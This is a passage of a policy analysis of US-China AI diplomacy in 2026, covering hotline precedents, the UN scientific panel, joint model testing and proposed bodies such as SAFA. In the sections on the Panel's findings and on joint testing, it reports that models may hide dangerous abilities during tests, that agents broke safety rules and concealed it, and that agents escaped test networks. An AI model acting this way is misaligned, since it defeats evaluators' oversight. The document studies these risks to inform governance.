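Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, which it saw as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

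The two delegations had also come for different purposes. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the US National Security Council and State Department treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China seemed to see them as part of a broader effort to stabilise relations, much like earlier climate talks. Talks meant to stabilise relations can succeed without settling anything technical, but they are also an obvious thing to suspend when relations worsen.

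Later that year China and the US agreed to hold a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round didn't happen, and official AI talks lapsed for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi did reach one understanding, affirming that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì* reports that both governments included the point in their written summaries. The Los Angeles Times describes the understanding as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the published wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. A country could still use AI to analyse radar data and alert a general to incoming missiles. Sullivan says he urged the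 incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest.

### The revival, May to September 2026

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, had alarmed the US and Chinese governments and revived the idea of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, US Treasury Secretary Bessent mentioned a "protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors, according to The Standard. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold a dialogue, but mentioned only promoting AI development and improving its governance.

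Each side has suggested that the other wanted the talks out of weakness. In July, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in the talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). After the September summit, Trump claimed that China wanted to stop American progress because it was far behind. He also set a limit on what he would share, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

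Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on 20 September to prepare for the Washington summit between Trump and Xi. China Daily's report of the meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade and has one sentence on AI, at the end. After the summit ended on 25 September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a separate channel for incidents. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government explained how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel.

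### Shenzhen, November 2026

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, three days after the new American restrictions on chips. China had threatened countermeasures but went ahead with the meeting. Afterwards, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the governments as having agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation were still unclear. In September they had agreed to establish a channel. The weaker wording is the newspaper's and may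 not reflect a change in the agreement, but no official text contradicts it.

The most newsworthy result, the understanding about humans in military decisions, came from Bessent's television interview with CNBC on 20 November. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. Bessent gave a broad version, covering "any military decisions", and a narrow one, under which "no major military operation" would start without a human, as quoted in a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Under the narrow version, a drone could still choose its own target once a human had launched the operation. Unlike the Lima understanding, this one has no agreed wording that a future president could hold the other side to.

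| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange, as announced in September | By November | In November 2026 |
| "Super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use the term | Beijing "respects" the American wording |
| Purpose | Trump: leave AI "exactly where it is", which he called China's position too | Xi: keep AI under human control and manage the rivalry |
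| Work planned for November | Testing before release, human control, prompt alerts | Risks and benefits, with no specific tasks listed |
| Military use, November | Humans take part in major decisions | Written account of the meeting asks for human control of AI generally |

The dispute over the name matters because it could leave the two sides disagreeing about what counts as an incident. China has neither confirmed nor denied that Xi accepted Trump's term, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. If "super intelligence" means every AI system, the two texts cover the same systems. If it means only the most powerful ones, a market crash caused by an ordinary trading program would be an incident for one side but not the other.

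It is also unclear whether the November round took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for it separate from the summit, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Accounts of Shenzhen describe a meeting of presidents rather than a session of AI officials. The governments may have counted the presidents' meeting as the November round, but it publicly settled nothing about staffing, thresholds or what should follow an alert. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent did not make clear whether the sides had agreed on a written mechanism or a schedule for more talks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

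### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering a way out took nearly twelve hours to reach the White House in full. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link the following June, and the link began working on 30 August 1963. It carried text by teleprinter rather than voice. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, which gave leaders time to think and removed the risk of misjudging a tone of voice.

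The memorandum required each government to keep its end working and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government, but it did not specify when the leaders should write. Operators tested the link every hour, with the Americans transmitting at even hours and the Soviets at odd ones. Both ends used the same commercially available cipher machines, so neither side had to reveal its own codes.

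The link had its first serious use in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier that US aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. Moscow could check this by watching the aircraft. Two days later, the Soviet premier used the same link to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance.

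In 1971, eight years after setting up the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on when they had to warn each other. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon it was also had to try to make it harmless. The same terms, applied to AI agents instead of nuclear weapons, would be a decent first draft of an AI agreement.

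From 1988 the two countries also ran nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange notices about missile launches and inspections in standard formats. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents as well, which is probably the closest precedent for the AI channel. President Obama's administration used them in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the warning, but a communication channel can't make a government regret a deliberate act.

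### Incidents at Sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and required ships on surveillance to keep a safe distance. It also set signals for announcing manoeuvres and called for several days' notice of exercises that might endanger shipping. After a collision the navies exchanged information through their attachés, without waiting for diplomats.

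Naval officers from both countries also met every year to review the previous year's incidents. They brought charts and photographs, argued over who had broken which rule, and kept most of their discussions out of the newspapers. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact stopped. By one often-cited count, incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1974.

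The agreement worked partly because both navies risked losing ships and sailors, and because its rules covered behaviour that a captain could see and photograph. It did not limit the size of either fleet or settle the governments' disputes. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the Americans' right to be there.

### Calls that nobody answered

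The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. They also signed a maritime agreement in 1998, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea, but it contained no rules of conduct like those in the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement.

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for eleven days. For the first few hours, Chinese officials didn't take the US ambassador's calls. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's adviser on Asia, complained that the hotline between the two countries had rung for hours in an empty room. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled the maritime safety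 meetings and calls between regional commanders. In February 2023 the Pentagon shot down a Chinese balloon and asked for a call between the defence ministers, but China declined.

Chinese officers leave calls unanswered for reasons other than bad equipment. They may lack the authority to speak before the party leadership has decided what to say. Chinese officials have also long compared such safeguards to a seat belt for a reckless driver, because they think the safeguards encourage American ships and planes to come closer. By that reasoning, refusing to answer is a way to make American forces more cautious.

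One call did work in October 2020, when intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart and assured him that no attack was coming. The two had known each other for about five years.

| | Hotline, with 1971 agreement | Incidents at Sea | US-China military lines | AI channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
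| Trigger | Leaders' judgement, plus unexplained nuclear incidents | Listed manoeuvres and collisions | The caller's judgement | None published |
| Who answers | Operators on duty day and night | Naval staff and attachés | Senior officers, if superiors allow it | Nobody named |
| Format | Written, in the sender's language | Agreed signals, reports through attachés | Mostly calls and meetings | None published |
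| Duty | Prompt delivery to the leader | Exchange of facts after an incident | None that held in a crisis | None published |
| Practice | Hourly tests | Yearly reviews | Meetings that China has suspended | None reported |

People at both ends routinely used the warning lines that worked, and each line had a task narrow enough to continue during disputes over other issues. The AI channel does not yet have routine users or such a narrow task. It also grew out of trade talks led by Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

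### Is an unfinished channel worth having?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. VOA reports that he told a panel talks could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees those risks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to start talking regularly before they need to. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University asks for somewhat more. He told The Straits Times that a key test was whether the leaders' agreements become working arrangements.

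Sceptics doubt that a line without operating rules changes anything. Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that the real questions were whether the text defines an incident and who staffs each end of the line. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts China's claim that it is not interested in human-level AI and wants the United States to negotiate with "clear-eyed expectations". The Los Angeles Times notes that American officials now believe earlier trade and cybersecurity deals with China put US companies at a disadvantage.

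A warning can reveal sensitive information to the rival receiving it. If the United States warned China that a new model had got through a particular kind of defence, China would learn what the model could do and where to look for the same weakness in American networks. Chan suggests starting with technical information that gives away no sensitive details. The five-fact message above reveals little beyond the fact that something went wrong.

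False alarms are a harder problem to solve. A warning prompts the recipient to search its networks, and the search may turn up intrusions unrelated to the incident. A government could also send a false warning as an alibi, claiming that agents it had sent to spy had escaped. In the earlier example, if attackers learned to send early warnings half the time instead of 5% of the time, a warning would lower the chance of an attack only from 20% to 17%. The sender would have to back the warning with a step that a spy would hate to take, such as shutting the agents down while the other side watched.

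The objections are good reasons to keep the messages short, but they are weak arguments against having a line. An unstaffed channel does some harm, because a government that expects an answer and gets none may take the silence as a sign of guilt. The easiest remedy, which dates from 1963, is for the two governments to name their offices and send each other test messages every day. They could do this without first agreeing on what an incident is. For a drill, American officials could send the five facts about the Hugging Face break-in, which are already public, and time Beijing's reply.

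## Shared scientific assessment and joint testing

The United States and China have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident, or even as AI. They could still agree on a test result, such as a particular model breaking out of a test network in three of 300 runs. Accepting that result would not require either country to change its policies, and both would want it before deciding what to do.

Some policy disputes stem from different estimates of risk. In the AI race experiment, restraint was the better choice only if the chance of ruin exceeded about 13%. A government that puts the chance at 5% will refuse a pause that another, at 30%, considers urgent, even if both want the same outcome. Evidence could bring their estimates closer, but each has reason to distrust evidence the other produced alone. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre evaluated models from the Chinese developer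 DeepSeek and announced that they were less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well have been right, but officials in Beijing were unlikely to treat them as neutral.

Governments can reduce this distrust by producing the evidence together. Scientists from many countries can review existing research, or government institutes can test the same models.

### The UN's panel of 40

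The UN's body for joint review is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provided for 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General put out an open call and recommended candidates, whom the Assembly appointed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. There were about 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

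The UN General Assembly adopted these terms without a vote in August 2025, but the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the Panel's members the following February. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, while 72 of the 193 member states did not vote at all. The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because it believed the Russian member had close links to a state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish rules for handling evidence and disagreement.

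Two American and two Chinese experts sit on the Panel despite the American vote. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Panel synthesises existing research and runs no experiments. It produces one report a year, plus briefs on urgent subjects. It is not allowed to prescribe policy or cover military AI, and the military exclusion is a serious limit. The two understandings on AI that the American and Chinese presidents reached, in Lima and Shenzhen, both concern military decisions, so the Panel can't supply facts for either.

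### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance. The Panel (2026) found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Models are getting better at recognising tests and could hide dangerous abilities during them. Nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which must choose between acting on thin evidence now and waiting for better evidence that could come too late.

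The Panel also listed questions it could not answer. It does not know how far AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic, and it found little evidence on whether existing AI rules work in practice. These admissions help in a negotiation because they make it harder for either side to claim that science has settled the matter. The report represents a "broad consensus", so no member had to endorse every point.

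On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It covers the Hugging Face break-in, for which OpenAI had accepted responsibility two months earlier. The brief's default reading is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that developers may be training agents in ways that give them their own goals, and that such agents can break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Someone who shares Yann LeCun's view that these were engineering failures could accept much of the brief.

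At the launch, several members criticised apocalyptic language about AI. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Joëlle Barral, another member at the event, is an executive at Google DeepMind. She presumably understands frontier models better than most outsiders, but her employer has an interest in what the Panel concludes.

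### Is the Panel non-political?

The Panel describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". McNeil (2026) disputes this in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, arguing that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk already involves political assumptions. The Panel warns that a few companies and countries control AI, yet it encourages poorer countries to attract private investment in AI infrastructure. McNeil argues that such investment would make those countries more dependent on the same companies.

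He has a point, and the Panel's report contains other examples. It starts from the premise that the UN is the leading forum for cross-border risks on this scale, and later suggests a UN platform as a promising place for governments, scientists and developers to talk. The American government rejects that premise, so it will probably see the suggestion as political.

But much of the report doesn't depend on the premise. The Panel estimates, for instance, that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15%. A government can dispute that estimate by counting the clusters again, whatever it thinks of the UN. The Panel would be easier to defend if it separated such findings from its suggestions about investment and institutions.

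### Reports that governments approve, and reports they don't

The International AI Safety Report is older than the Panel and has a narrower subject, the risks of general-purpose AI. Britain commissioned it from Bengio after hosting the Bletchley summit. The UK government (2025) agreed to run its secretariat until participating countries found a long-term host. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published by Britain's technology department (DSIT), explains that advisers nominated by governments comment on drafts but the chair has the final say. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

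Bengio leads both the Panel and the Safety Report, and the Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report on the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies. A government that thinks Bengio overestimates the dangers could reasonably treat the reports as one opinion.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments much more control. Scientists write the reports, and delegates from up to 195 governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters.

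| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The chair | A bureau that governments elect |
| Who approves the text | The members, by broad consensus | The chair | Governments, line by line for the summary |
| Time needed | Three months for the first report | About a year per edition | Five to eight years for a full assessment |

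Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later. In 1995, oil exporters including Saudi Arabia fought over the wording but eventually accepted the finding of "a discernible human influence on global climate". Negotiators could build on that finding in Kyoto two years later. But a government that approves a summary may still refuse to endorse the report. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, and that December the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at a climate conference.

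When governments approve a summary, they can also remove inconvenient facts. In 2014 they cut figures on emissions by country income group from a summary, although the figures stayed in the full report. In an AI summary, China might want softer wording on open-weight models, which most of its developers release, and the United States might object to a statement that safety depends on companies' goodwill.

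The 1.5°C report took two years from agreed outline to approved summary. The UN Panel cites research showing that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks would become 11 to 64 times longer over two years, and an AI summary that took as long would describe systems that developers had long since replaced. The approval session took less than a week. Writing and rounds of review took up most of the two years, and they also helped make governments willing to approve the text.

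Governments could use a small part of this procedure for AI. Once a year they could approve a single page of factual statements, while the UN Panel continued to publish its briefs without seeking approval. The Hugging Face brief would have been much less useful if the Panel had waited for the American and Chinese governments to approve it.

### Testing models together

Governments that test AI work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name a year later, when members decided to focus on the science of measurement, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members,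 which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint exercises. In the pilot, in November 2024, it tested one model on two platforms and compared how differences in method changed the results. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led members in checking whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

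The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes one part, led by Singapore, that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models worked as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including English and Telugu. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who knew each language then checked those judgments.

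Even in their best languages, one agent passed only about 57% of the time and the other about 35%. An earlier exercise used ordinary conversation and had top rates of around 99%, though its models and tasks were different. The judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages.

In the cybersecurity part, testers from Britain, the EU and Australia ran two open-source models on hacking challenges. They varied one setting at a time, such as how random the model's output was or how much text it could produce before they stopped it. Doubling the text limit made almost no difference, but more randomness made one model less accurate. The testers also found software faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, and such faults could make a model with dangerous hacking skills look harmless.

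The testers wanted to learn about methods and kept the models anonymous, so governments can't use the results to identify which products should concern them. But the results show how easily two honest governments could disagree. Suppose a treaty required a 300-run test, and one side used a judge model while the other used people. At a 23% rate of disagreement, they would classify 69 of the runs differently. The actual number would probably be lower because a break-in leaves clearer traces than a fraud does, but if a single failure decides the outcome, even one disputed run could change it.

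The network's testing seems to have slowed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a November study of members' roles in the exercises, found no published exercise after the one in July 2025, in which the United States took no part. Members have since written guidance instead, completing their first joint document on good practice in time for a 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance should make results easier to compare, but members have published no joint test of agents since the break-ins of 2026.

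### What the institutes keep to themselves

Members agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to withhold as an open question. Canada's institute has since proposed "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish their aims and methods but withhold jailbreak details and data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. Publishing this material could help attackers or let developers train their models on the test questions.

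This advice is about publication, but members also appear to be careful about what they share with one another. The hacking test used public challenges and models that anyone could download, so members did not have to share secrets. The American and British institutes, which are closer partners, went further in late 2024 by jointly testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This required the companies' permission as well as trust between the two governments.

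American and Chinese institutes could start joint testing the way the network's hacking test started, by running the same open-weight models on the same public tasks and comparing their results. Neither would have to show the other an unreleased model, and both would learn whether they count failures the same way.

### What rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways joint safety research could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a hidden weakness in software that both sides use. They conclude that research on verification and shared protocols is probably best suited to cooperation. The table gives rough judgements of how their concerns apply to some examples.

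| Knowledge | Would it strengthen the rival's AI? | Would it reveal secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent escaped from a badly configured network | Hardly | Few, if the report leaves out the model's abilities |
| A procedure for shutting down escaped agents | Hardly | Few |
| A way to check claims about chips or training runs | Hardly | Some, if it exposes what inspectors can't see |
| A training method that makes models follow instructions | Yes | Perhaps commercial ones |
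| Test questions on biological weapons | Not directly | Many, including which knowledge is dangerous |

Joint research on verification by rival states has a good precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists took their instruments to each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each. The two governments had argued for years about how to check compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests. The experiment helped settle the argument, and both governments ratified the treaty in 1990.

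According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union even earlier, in the early 1960s, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered the United States too. These locks stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. The early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked.

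Sharing the device itself is harder. The New York Times reported in 2007 that American officials had considered giving such locks to Pakistan after 2001 but decided against it, partly because the technology would have revealed too much. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. An AI laboratory would have similar doubts about monitoring software from a rival country, but it could accept a written description and build its own version.

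### Can safety and capability be separated?

Sceptics say that AI has no equivalent of the lock, because a method that makes a model safer usually makes it more useful too. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, published an influential version in 2017. Five years later OpenAI used the technique to make ChatGPT, and developers in both countries now rely on it.

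The objection is largely right about training methods. It is much weaker for a procedure specifying whom officials should call, or for a report that a contractor left a test network connected to the internet, because neither would help anyone train a better model. American and Chinese researchers also share some knowledge already. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with researchers in China than in any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

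The sceptics have a better argument about deployment. A developer that can contain a dangerous model may run one it would otherwise have left alone. Nuclear locks had a similar side effect, since they made it less risky to station weapons abroad. Whether the United States should help a Chinese laboratory with containment therefore depends on what that laboratory would do without help. The help makes Americans safer if the laboratory would run the model anyway, but removes a reason to wait if it would otherwise have waited.

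## Coordination bodies: functions, members and votes

The UN Panel can describe a danger and government institutes can measure it, but neither can require developers to address it. In 2026 several governments and companies called for a new body with more power, and most named an earlier body as a model. Whether that model would work depends on what the new body is supposed to do.

Most of the designs go back to papers from 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) describes four: a commission that works out what scientists agree on, an organisation that sets standards and checks compliance, a partnership that widens access to the technology, and a joint laboratory for safety research. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues) proposes certifying countries instead of companies. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and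 Villalobos) reviews the field and lists seven types of institution, including bodies for emergencies.

The scientific commission has advanced furthest of the four bodies in the first paper, because the UN Panel does that job. The September 2026 Call for Control asked for something like the standards organisation. A proposed UN fund for AI loosely resembles the partnership for access, but *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reported in July that it was too early to discuss figures. The joint laboratory has advanced least.

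### What a body can do

A body can convene governments, set standards, certify, inspect or run joint research. The table gives a rough judgement of what each function needs.

| Function | Members it needs | Money | Voting rule that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convene | Everyone affected | A small secretariat | None, since participants only talk |
| Set standards | Those who must follow them, and outside experts | Modest, if members lend staff | A large majority, so that revision stays possible |
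| Certify | Examiners with no stake in the result | Fees from applicants | Experts decide, and the applicant has no vote |
| Inspect | Every party that might cheat | Large, and guaranteed in advance | A majority, so that a suspect can't block an inspection |
| Run joint research | Those who pay and share the results | The most, mainly for computing power | A large majority of those who pay |

A forum benefits from each participant that joins, whereas an inspectorate can work without most countries as long as it includes any that might cheat. Problems arise when one body takes on several functions with a single set of members and one voting rule. The Call proposes that one institution set standards, verify compliance and convene states, although each of these functions needs different members and voting rules.

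The next table compares five designs through an existing or planned example of each.

| | Open forum | Industry self-regulator | Club of regulators | Treaty agency | Certification of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | UN Global Dialogue | SAFA (planned) | Financial Stability Board | International Atomic Energy Agency | Civil aviation |
| Who sits | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | Financial authorities | About 180 states, 35 of them on the board | 193 states |
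| Who votes | Nobody | Not announced | Nobody: it works by consensus | Each board member has one vote | An elected council |
| Who pays | The UN and donors | The companies | Mostly the central banks' own bank in Basel | Member states, the richest most | Member states |
| What it can compel | Nothing | Nothing announced | Nothing by law | Inspections, where a state has agreed to them | Audits of governments, which other states can back by restricting flights |

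### An open forum: the UN Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Donmez reports that one of them counted more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries. Every government had an equal seat. The UN had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and computers) first. Most other groups put safety first.

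That finding may be the Dialogue's most useful result. It suggests that a typical government at the UN would want something in return for supporting safety rules, such as training or computing power. The formal outcome was thin. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes a general appeal for such a system. The General Assembly had designed the Dialogue to end with a summary by the chairs instead of a negotiated text, so no participant could be outvoted or bound by the result. The next session is due in New York in May 2027 (Wang and Chen, 2026, *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*).

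Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that week that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She also told governments not to wait for agreement before protecting children from AI.

After the Dialogue, the UN launched a smaller body, the AI for Good Global Commission. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Stokel-Walker reports that the commission is supposed to widen access to AI and build trust rather than regulate, and that it has no members from civil society or universities. Critics objected in an open letter. A commission of this size can decide faster than a conference of 4,000 people, but the groups it leaves out are among those most likely to notice when AI harms somebody.

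### An industry self-regulator: SAFA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. Developers would show it new models 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight*. The industry would provide most of the funding, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power. Hassabis modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers under government oversight (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

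By late September the plan still had industry funding but had lost government backing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would set up SAFA on their own, by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (Li, 2026), the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but work on it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

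SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier promises into specific requirements and accredit auditors. Accrediting auditors is urgent because the signatories of the White House Accord are due to hire theirs by the end of December, probably before SAFA can say who is qualified.

Much else was unsettled. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave testing to the US government's centre, which some members thought lacked the resources. It had discussed possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but some of them had not yet been approached. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face assessment in the first round. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out SAFA's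 enforcement powers.

FINRA has such powers because the government backs it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and more than 3,000 have. FINRA examines and fines its members and can expel them, and expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. Its board has more governors from outside the industry than from inside. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Government backing also limits FINRA. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through its fast-track procedure before the Commission had a chance to review the decision.

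A company that left SAFA would lose very little by comparison. Its customers could still buy its models, and it might even gain from releasing them while its rivals waited. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is therefore a better comparison than FINRA, because INPO, like SAFA, has no legal power over its members.

American utilities founded INPO in 1979, months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The reports are confidential, but chief executives hear one another's grades at a yearly meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal nuclear regulator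 found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

Three conditions helped INPO, and SAFA has at most one of them. First, another accident anywhere could have ended nuclear power in America, so each utility had a reason to care about the others' plants. AI companies may have come to feel the same about one another after the break-ins of 2026. Second, every utility belonged to INPO, and they mostly served separate regions and did not compete for customers. SAFA's founders compete fiercely, and several important developers are not members. Third, the utilities knew that a regulator could close a plant if INPO failed, whereas no federal agency can shut a model down for breaking SAFA's rules.

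Outsiders worry instead that SAFA will be strong enough to keep them out. The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Both worries could be right, since a body can be too weak to restrain its founders and still write standards that a small company can't afford to meet.

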